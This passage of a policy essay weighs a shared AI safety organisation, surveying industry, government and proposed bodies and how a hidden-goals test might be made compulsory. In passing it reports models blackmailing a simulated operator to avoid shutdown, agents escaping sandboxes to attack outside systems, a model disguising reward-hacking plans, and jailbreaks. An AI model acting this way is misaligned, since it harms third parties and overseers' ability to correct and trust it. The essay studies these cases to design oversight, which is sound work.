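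It is harder to plan when rivals will trust each other. OpenAI and Anthropic published results from a pilot in 2025 in which they tested each other's models. They also came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). Access for independent evaluators has been easier to arrange. In mid-September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and the embedded assessments began about nine weeks later.

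### Will the right methods be ready?

If the safety methods AGI needs take as long to reach products as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, researchers who start work only at deployment will finish years too late.

OpenAI's preparations for its Astra model show the risk of leaving safeguards until late. The Preparedness Framework specified none for models at the "critical" level of capability, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. In 2026 it classed Astra as critical in cyber operations but had not yet added them, and Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards that followed as improvised. OpenAI did slow its training and promise to update the framework. But missing methods were only part of the problem that summer. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it had not run them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging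 Face attack. Starting research earlier would not have fixed that, but an organisation with the power to require monitoring might have.

The opposing argument is that nobody can prepare methods for a system whose design is unknown. Miles Brundage made a version of it in his comments in *Superintelligence 28*. He thought "AI" was too coarse a category for planning collaboration, because the form and urgency of collaboration depend on what developers are building. He also thought a highly secretive international effort made less sense if building AI turned out to be a long, incremental process. This was a good reason to wait in the mid-2010s, when few people expected language models to lead the field, but it is weaker now that researchers can study systems much closer to AGI. Early work can also carry over to later designs, as learning from human feedback did from simulated robots to chatbots,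 although one success is little evidence of how often that happens.

Bostrom's other difficulty, that few people see the project as important, has largely disappeared. In September 2026 Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the three companies had by then been working together for several weeks, and that many people suspected ulterior motives.

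### The risk of locking in mistakes

Forethought worries mainly that early deals will lead people to make major decisions before they understand them. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had never owned shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a small group of insiders became very rich.

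Forethought suggests capping how much anyone can sign away and allowing a later review to void deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Another safeguard is a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But parties who expect to renegotiate may race to gain the stronger position before the date comes.

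A safety organisation would be easier to correct than a division of the world's resources. Its members could quickly replace an outdated test, but would find it much harder to take votes away from a founder. Founders can therefore guess about methods, as long as they set a date for reviewing votes and membership.

The attempt to control nuclear weapons after the Second World War is a warning about leaving negotiations too late. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which a treaty would ban the weapons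 and require their destruction within three months, and controls would follow. That December ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Each side wanted disarmament and inspection in the order that suited its position. The American plan would have kept the American monopoly during the transition, while the Soviet plan would have ended it before inspectors could look for a Soviet bomb programme. This fits the argument for agreeing before anyone leads. But in 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to raise international control with Moscow before the bomb was finished, and they refused, so distrust might have defeated a deal at any date.

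Some campaigners want an order similar to Gromyko's for AI, with the treaty first and the institution second. There are precedents for both orders. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and its inspectorate opened when the treaty took effect in 1997. The IAEA opened 11 years before governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty could rely on an agency that already had inspectors. Compulsory inspections require a treaty first, because inspectors cannot enter a country without its consent. A laboratory or testing body can start without a treaty because it needs only its members' consent.

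### Found it now, keep a plan ready, or wait for a trigger

An organisation founded now would have time to hire people, gain access to models and make mistakes while the consequences are still small. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, similarly recommended that policymakers work harder on today's coordination problems to gain experience for larger ones, and that international forums spend more time on hypothetical cases. But a weak early body might make a stronger one look unnecessary.

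Governments could instead write a complete design, including a treaty text, and keep it until a crisis makes adopting it politically possible. This costs little and commits nobody. Crises do create such openings. The American nuclear industry, for example, founded a safety body within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But a plan has no staff or access to models, and it goes out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, and the document did not reflect the company's new structure. The event that persuades politicians that AGI is near may also reveal who is ahead, which would make equal terms hard to negotiate.

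Developers could also promise now to join forces when some agreed event occurs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists, among possible collaborations, an agreement to pause development if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. The best-known conditional promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing and start assisting

In the charter, OpenAI limited the promise to a project that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

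The charter names no judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. It could consider the rival careless, put the rival's chance of success at 45%, or believe that the two were level and so the rival was not getting there first. The promise might therefore never take effect in a close race, which is when race models predict the fewest precautions. It would also apply only once OpenAI was behind. In the two-developer example, the trailing company would give up a race worth 14 to it, which is far less than the leader would give up but still a sacrifice unless the leader offers something in return.

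OpenAI's original restructuring plan, from December 2024, did not mention the promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware brought it back, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's new for-profit company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and the agreement can end only with both parties' written consent. Delaware's attorney general also made following those principles a condition of not objecting to the restructuring (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain argues, however, that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. An attorney general could plausibly sue if OpenAI withdrew the charter, but winning an order to stop competing would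 be much harder because nobody has defined when the promise's conditions are met.

OpenAI's more recent statements give the promise little weight. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles*, and the promise is not among them. He did expect periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its work. According to Willison (2026), another of its commitments tied to AGI appeared to lapse on 27 April. This was a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, but it also praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration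 of power.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the agreements with the attorneys general remain, so the promise formally stands. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to it and to describe what it had done to prepare.

In a stronger version, several developers would make the promise to one another and tie it to the result of an agreed test, with an outsider as judge. Someone would have to develop that test and get access to the models before the promise was triggered, so this version also needs at least a small organisation early on.

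## Does such an organisation already exist?

No existing organisation both develops safety methods and has the power to make frontier developers use them. Frontier developers exchange some warnings, government institutes test models, and a British-led fund pays for alignment research with public and company money. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also began planning a standards body.

The last three rows of the table cover a proposal, a plan and a pledge from 2026.

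| Body | Who belongs | What it spends | What it may see | What it can require | Does it develop safety methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta since 2024 | Over $10 million through its AI Safety Fund | Whatever members choose to share | Nothing | It pays outsiders to, on a small scale |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | The two companies | No joint budget | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Nothing | No, only tests |
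| Britain's AI Security Institute | The British government | About £66 million a year | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Nothing | Yes, as well as testing |
| Alignment Project | A British-led group of governments, companies and charities | £27 million by February 2026 | No special access | Only the terms of its grants | Yes, by funding researchers |
| Hassabis's standards body | Any developer whose models score high enough | "Substantial" sums, mostly from industry | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later a pass before release in the US | Mainly tests |
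| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it in reports |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No joint budget | Nothing jointly; each company has its own auditor | Nothing enforceable | No |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Its stated aims, which include advancing safety research and identifying best practices, resemble those of a shared safety organisation, but in practice it is more like a technical committee. Its staff bring members' safety researchers together and publish reports on questions such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It has no laboratory, and members face no penalty for ignoring its reports.

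The Forum's research money goes through the AI Safety Fund, which the founders and several philanthropists announced in October 2023. The fund gives grants to independent researchers, largely to improve evaluations. In late 2025, it awarded about $5 million to 11 projects. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until 2025, when the institute closed and the Forum took over. This is a weakness in the design, because companies now manage grants to people who may find fault with their models, but the fund's small size is probably the greater limitation.

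In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The initial focus was on advanced cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If one company finds a way around its own safeguards, it can tell the others before criminals try the same method on them.

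Sharing works best when a warning reveals little about what a company has built. A jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) is easy to share because everyone wants to fix it and it gives no one a lead. A dangerous new capability is harder to share because members would be telling their closest rivals what is now possible. In Ding's model of safety warnings, the most advanced labs stay silent more often for this reason. The agreement probably does more to spread news of common flaws than to reveal how far ahead a member is.

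### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, and each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An AI agent did much of the work, acting out long conversations and tasks with each model and looking for bad behaviour. Anthropic judged that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with drug synthesis or planning a terrorist attack. All the models, including Anthropic's, would at least sometimes try to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid a shutdown if the scenario gave them a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

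OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

These results are useful to the company whose models were tested, since a rival's tests can find problems that its own have missed. They are less useful for ranking the two companies, because there was no common set of tests and each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

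The exercise also came too late to affect any decision to release the models. By the time the companies published their findings, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Neither company had promised to fix what the other found. Access could also be withdrawn. That summer, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. The two companies' later deal to stress-test each other's AI also fell through.

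A shared organisation could remove some of these difficulties by having its own staff run the same tests on every company's models. Companies might also find it easier to share access to an unreleased model with such an organisation than with a competitor.

### Government institutes and the Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, already tests models for several companies. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30, some of them before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

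These institutes have no power to delay a model, but companies act on some of their findings. In 2025 CAISI's researchers discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. By combining them with a known technique for hijacking agents, an attacker could have taken control of the computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The repair was cheap, and the fault would have embarrassed the company and harmed its customers, so this case is little evidence of how a company would respond if an institute recommended something slow or expensive.

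The British institute also develops safety methods. It offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free, and its researchers work on alignment and on "control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad goals. In its daily work it is the nearest thing to a joint safety laboratory, but it answers to one government. An international network of such institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, has run joint testing exercises, but it has no laboratory and no authority over developers.

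The Alignment Project comes closest to pooling money for safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Researchers can apply for grants of up to £1 million, and some also receive computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's £5.6 million helped raise the total to £27 million. The institute also announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

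Two rival developers and several governments are paying into one fund for alignment research, which is a large part of what supporters of a shared body want. But the contributions are voluntary, so the project does not prevent free-riding. Its grants do not give recipients a right to study the companies' unreleased models, and no contributor has to use the methods they produce.

The European Union has the opposite combination, with strong powers and little research. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, demand access to them and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No voluntary body has powers this strong. But the Commission is a regulator, and the Act largely leaves developers to choose their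 own safety methods. Its power to require a developer to reduce a risk is of limited use if no good method for doing so exists.

### Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026 it looked as if the United States might create a federal regulator. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach Khan calls "reverse federalism". In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm Haug Partners, the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and carry out plans for catastrophic risks before deploying new models. It would also give CAISI the authority to make rules.

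The government meanwhile froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

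Hassabis published an alternative on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his proposal, the United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". The rules could cover open and closed models from any country. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

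At first, frontier developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and look for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. The body would consult developers on the tests at first, and later write some that developers never saw, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

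Hassabis wanted the body to open before the end of 2026 and told Axios that other company heads agreed with the general direction. Dario Amodei had called for a government agency instead, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

The proposal is strong on testing and could become strong on enforcement. Hassabis suggested that the body might coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. That would go well beyond what FINRA does, and is the part of the plan most directly relevant to the race.

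It is weaker on timing and research. A review in the last 30 days before release would come after the developer had trained the model and probably started using it internally. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during training and testing, before such a review would have begun. A month may also be too short to fix a problem with a model's goals, rather than just add a filter or delay the launch.

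Hassabis left most safety research to the developers, and the body would encourage them to fund it properly. The body would still influence which methods they used. For example, one suggested test is whether a model produces reasoning that people can read, which makes the model easier to monitor. But a body that mainly writes tests can only require methods that someone has already developed.

### A standards authority without the government

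The federal version stalled within about two months. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but too few Trump officials backed it. The three companies then decided to go ahead without the government.

Much of what is known about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's plan for a standards body comes from unnamed sources. In The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, people familiar with the matter said talks had begun before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

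The other details are less certain. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, again citing unnamed people, that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

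According to later reports, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders had considered several well-known people to run it, but the reports did not mention anyone being chosen. They also did not mention a budget, which models the authority's staff could examine, or any power to punish a member.

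Without the government, the authority could require much less. Most brokers have to belong to FINRA, but an AI developer could refuse to join a private authority, or leave when a standard became expensive. The authority might still have some influence if customers, insurers or investors insisted on its certificates. The reported plan covers only three companies, although others might join. If Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers stayed out, the members would have a reason to keep standards fairly weak where strict ones would slow them down.

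The lack of a federal partner also has an advantage, because the companies could open the authority without waiting for Congress or the White House. It could then build up staff and working tests before a law gave it more power. But the reported plan contains no research programme, so an authority opened in this form would be a standards and testing body that depended on others for safety methods.

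### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The commitments are therefore not limited to future systems that exceed human ability.

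The text is a single page, with the signatures on another. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company should

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
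- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls; and
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

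The accord covered training, which was an improvement on a review just before release. But Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that their safeguards didn't always work. Anthropic, for example, had by then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. A company can satisfy the accord by having controls and auditors, even if the controls later fail.

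The outside audits could be the most valuable part of the accord, but it does not require companies to publish the results, and there is no common standard for what an auditor must check. The Standards Authority could supply one if it opens and certifies auditors as planned. Private groups have also begun to write standards. The start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025 with help from several prominent AI companies. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

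Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race, because it does not change what a developer gains from speed. A racing lab needs a 0.083 cut in cumulative hazard before it accepts another month's delay. Only 0.0075 of that comes from the labs' impatience and the danger that each ignores because it falls on the others. The remaining nine-tenths comes from the contest for the commercial prize. The accord does not limit capability research or change the prize, so each lab chooses the same speed as before.

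In the model, audits can still lower risk by making labs do more or better safety work. If audits made safety research 1.25 to 2 times as productive, the labs would speed up and cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit. Gan adds that turning the accord into law would not change this, because the law would still let each lab choose its own speed.

This conclusion follows almost directly from how the model defines speed and safety, and it leaves out one way the accord could matter. A board committee that took its job seriously might stop a training run until engineers had fixed a fault, which would slow that company, although its rivals could carry on. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. The evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest would reveal hidden progress to rivals, but the accord's auditors would not if they reported only to the company's own board.

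### What nobody yet does

Suppose researchers with a grant from the Alignment Project invent a reliable way to detect hidden goals in a model. They would first need to know whether it works on the strongest models, including unreleased ones. The British institute might be able to find out if the models' developers gave it access. The Frontier Model Forum could then publish a report recommending the method, and its members could tell one another about any flaws they found.

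Now suppose the method works but delays each new model by two months. A developer that adopts it alone may lose its lead, and none of the voluntary bodies can make its rivals adopt it. The European Commission could force a developer to deal with a serious risk, but it does not run a programme to develop and prove methods on developers' unreleased models. An American body with the final powers Hassabis proposed could make the method part of the test for release. The Standards Authority might do the same for its members, depending on its powers, which its founders have not announced.

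No existing organisation therefore takes a safety method from research to compulsory use by all frontier developers. That requires a regular way to try new methods on unreleased models, agreement on when the evidence is good enough, and a rule that applies to all competitors at the same time. Researchers and officials can already do some of this separately. The companies' plans for 2027 would expand testing and rules, but would not establish a reliable link with research.

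## What should the organisation be mandated to do?

Founders would have to choose between three mandates. The organisation could do safety research that developers are free to ignore. It could do this research and also require its members to use the methods that work. Or it could build AGI itself, so that nobody else does. A broader mandate could change more of what developers do, but fewer of them would accept it.

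The hypothetical test for hidden goals, which delays each new model by two months, would fare very differently under the three mandates. The test would monitor a model's internal activity while the model works and check for patterns that tend to appear when a model pursues an undisclosed goal.

| Mandate | What developers would give up | Who would decide whether they run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety laboratory | Some staff, and some privacy about their models | Each developer |
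| Laboratory with compulsory methods | The right to release a model without using the required methods | The members together, or a government |
| Sole builder of AGI | Training frontier models of their own | The builder's leaders |

### A joint safety laboratory

Ho and colleagues modelled their AI Safety Project on CERN and on ITER, an international effort to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. The Project would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and would get access to leading models through agreements with developers. Its staff would include leading experts in AI and safety, and its reputation and equipment might also attract people new to safety work. The staff would study how to detect dangerous behaviour in models and train it out of them, how to monitor models in use, and how to respond to accidents.

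The Project would not have to be an intergovernmental body like CERN or ITER, since many safety experts work in companies and civil society. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AGI developers and civil society groups to lead it at first. They wanted a broad membership in the long run, so that the research would influence developers around the world. The Project would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Member states could jointly own its other inventions, or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join.

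Getting access to models would be the hardest part. A researcher with access might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), use its answers to build an imitation, or work out how its developer built it. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership, dividing information between teams and matching the type of access to the research. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour just by sending it prompts, but they need the weights to study its internal workings, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

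The hidden-goals test would need the model's weights. An older model might not be a good substitute, because a newer one could represent its goals differently. Brundage suggests letting outside scientists study the most capable models through specially designed interfaces, on site, or both. OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026 are a small step in that direction.

With only a research mandate, the laboratory would publish the test and each developer would decide whether to run it. A developer six months ahead might accept a two-month delay from running it, but one six weeks ahead would lose its lead unless its rivals ran the test too.

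ITER is also a discouraging model for a laboratory that has to keep up with private companies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion start-ups are on track to overtake it. A safety laboratory would not have to build a reactor, but slow decisions among its members could delay it in the same way.

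### Which research could rivals share?

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the points on which they broadly agreed. The contributors, who all took part as individuals, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

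Companies and countries may compete on much of the research that the document covers, but it also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain by sharing even with a competitor. Boeing and Airbus share safety information for the same reason. These areas include risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which a developer should act), records of serious incidents, and lessons about which ways of managing risk have worked or failed. A developer might also want to warn others that a new system could help criminals around the world. It would be more cautious about sharing methods that bring out more dangerous abilities in a model, because others could use them to do harm.

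Bucknall and colleagues looked at the harder case of cooperation between countries that see each other as threats. They asked whether joint work would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | A main worry about sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
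| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries and companies could bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | Members could use it to build more capable models |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon | The work could reveal national security secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly means confirming a claim a developer has already made, and writing protocols mostly means recording what everyone already knows. A rival could still hide a backdoor in a verification tool, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

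*The Singapore Consensus* is more optimistic about evaluations and says rivals could share some of them. The two views are compatible, because a developer can announce that a model has failed a test without revealing how the test works. Two companies in the same country also have fewer military secrets to protect from each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war. The early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

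Alignment methods are often harder to share than locks on bombs, because many of them also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. A laboratory with both American and Chinese members might therefore find it easiest to develop ways of checking models and draft common rules, and might have to leave much of alignment research to groups with narrower membership. The hidden-goals test would be a borderline case, because its design might reveal little about how to build a stronger model, but whoever ran it would have to read a rival's weights.

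### Would developers cut their own safety work?

Ho and colleagues worried that a shared laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch new models being developed and advise the people building them. They proposed letting researchers keep their company jobs while holding a second post or an advisory role at the Project. This would keep expertise inside the companies, but it would not stop a company from shrinking its safety team on the grounds that it now had a share in a larger one.

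If developers cut safety staff when they set up a shared laboratory, the harm depends partly on how much they already share. Suppose three developers each employ 100 safety researchers. Each sends 30 of them to the laboratory and dismisses another 10, so the total falls from 300 to 270. If the developers had always kept their results secret, each could previously use the work of only its own 100 researchers, and can now use the work of 150, its own 60 and the laboratory's 90. If they had always published everything, each would have gone from using the work of 300 people to using that of 270.

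Even with secretive developers, each company's own safety team would be 40% smaller, and that team would have to fit any new method into the company's training. Members would be tempted to cut in-house work because they would receive each other's results anyway. They could prevent the cuts by agreeing on a minimum amount of in-house safety work and counting contributions to the laboratory on top of it.

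A large project could also crowd out independent research groups. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) suggests giving these groups significant influence over the project's research priorities, or even recruiting them to run it.

### Would it fall behind the companies?

A laboratory that cannot study frontier models may spend its time on problems that the companies have already solved or that no longer matter. It could avoid this by training its own models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would research the reliability and inner workings of AI, then scale up the most promising approaches into cutting-edge systems. Its researchers could study these systems without a company's permission. The paper argues that a newcomer could succeed because success no longer depends only on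 money and computing power, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had done well with relatively few resources.

An institution like this would also be a new competitor. Its founders would expect it to strengthen European industry as well as make AI more trustworthy, and those aims would conflict whenever a safety problem required delay. Its safety methods might also not work on American or Chinese models, whose developers would have no duty to try them.

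The Foundation for American Innovation would go further by having the United States government train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build. Researchers could then discover dangerous abilities years before such models reached the market. They would work in air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. The Foundation accepts the risk that the project might create the danger it was studying. It argues that it is better to catch an unfriendly AI under controlled conditions, and that a failure there would give governments solid grounds for shutting such work down.

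The argument depends on the conditions really being controlled. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that escaped onto the internet in 2026, although an air gap would be a stronger barrier than its sandbox was. Studying members' newest models on the companies' premises seems better. Researchers could study up-to-date models without creating another competitor or training anything more dangerous than the companies already had. But they would depend on the companies' goodwill unless membership required them to give access.

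### A laboratory whose methods members must use

Under this mandate, the organisation would develop a method and make it a condition of releasing a model. Before it could require the hidden-goals test, other researchers would have to replicate the result, and the organisation's staff would have to try the test on members' models and write a rule. After release, staff would have to check whether the rule was working. The process could fail at any of these steps.

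Song and colleagues recommend checking safety methods on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately made flawed. Suppose the inventors planted a hidden goal in 20 of 40 small models, and their test detected 18 of the 20 and wrongly flagged one of the other 20. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 25%. If a second team got the same rates with 400 models, the ranges would narrow to about 85% to 94% for detection and 2% to 9% for false alarms.

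Replication would not show whether planted goals resemble those that arise by accident in ordinary training. If planted goals were easier to find than accidental ones, the test could work in every laboratory and still fail on a real product. Song and colleagues note that measurements of AI risk often have this weakness and generally lack standardisation and precision.

The organisation would next need access to its members' models. Song and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which outside testers have no direct access to a model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. This would protect the developer's secrets and make it harder to prepare a model for the tests. They think such systems are possible, but engineers still have to build them, and researchers have not yet settled how much access each kind of test needs. A member could also undermine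 the trial by providing an old model or granting access only after fixing a release date.

The written rule could specify either a procedure or an outcome. A procedure such as "run this test before release" is easy to check but goes out of date. An outcome such as "show that the model is unlikely to have a hidden goal" would let developers switch to better methods, but someone would have to judge their evidence. Bucknall and colleagues think governments could agree more easily on outcomes.

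The rule would also have to specify what happens when the test flags a model. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 new models have a hidden goal. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would flag 45 of them, along with about 48 harmless models, and miss five. Banning every flagged model would block more harmless models than dangerous ones, and companies would fight the rule. Requiring further investigation would be easier to defend, but a company in a hurry could keep investigating until it found an excuse to dismiss the result.

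Writing the rule could take too long. Ho and colleagues warn that setting standards tends to be slow, especially when many countries take part, and suggest that smaller groups of leading AI states could deal with urgent risks first. Members might also push for standards that suit their own products.

Checks after release matter because testers miss things. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the model's release. The organisation would need incident reports from its members and would have to repeat its tests when a developer changed a model.

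A compulsory test can also stop working if developers train their models to pass it. Song and colleagues describe a model that exploited flaws in how its developer scored its programming work and wrote openly about its plans to do so. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them. Training models until the hidden-goals test stopped flagging them might likewise produce models that hid their goals better, and a pass would then be falsely reassuring. The rule should therefore ban developers from using the test in training, and the organisation should keep some versions of it secret, as Hassabis proposed for his standards body.

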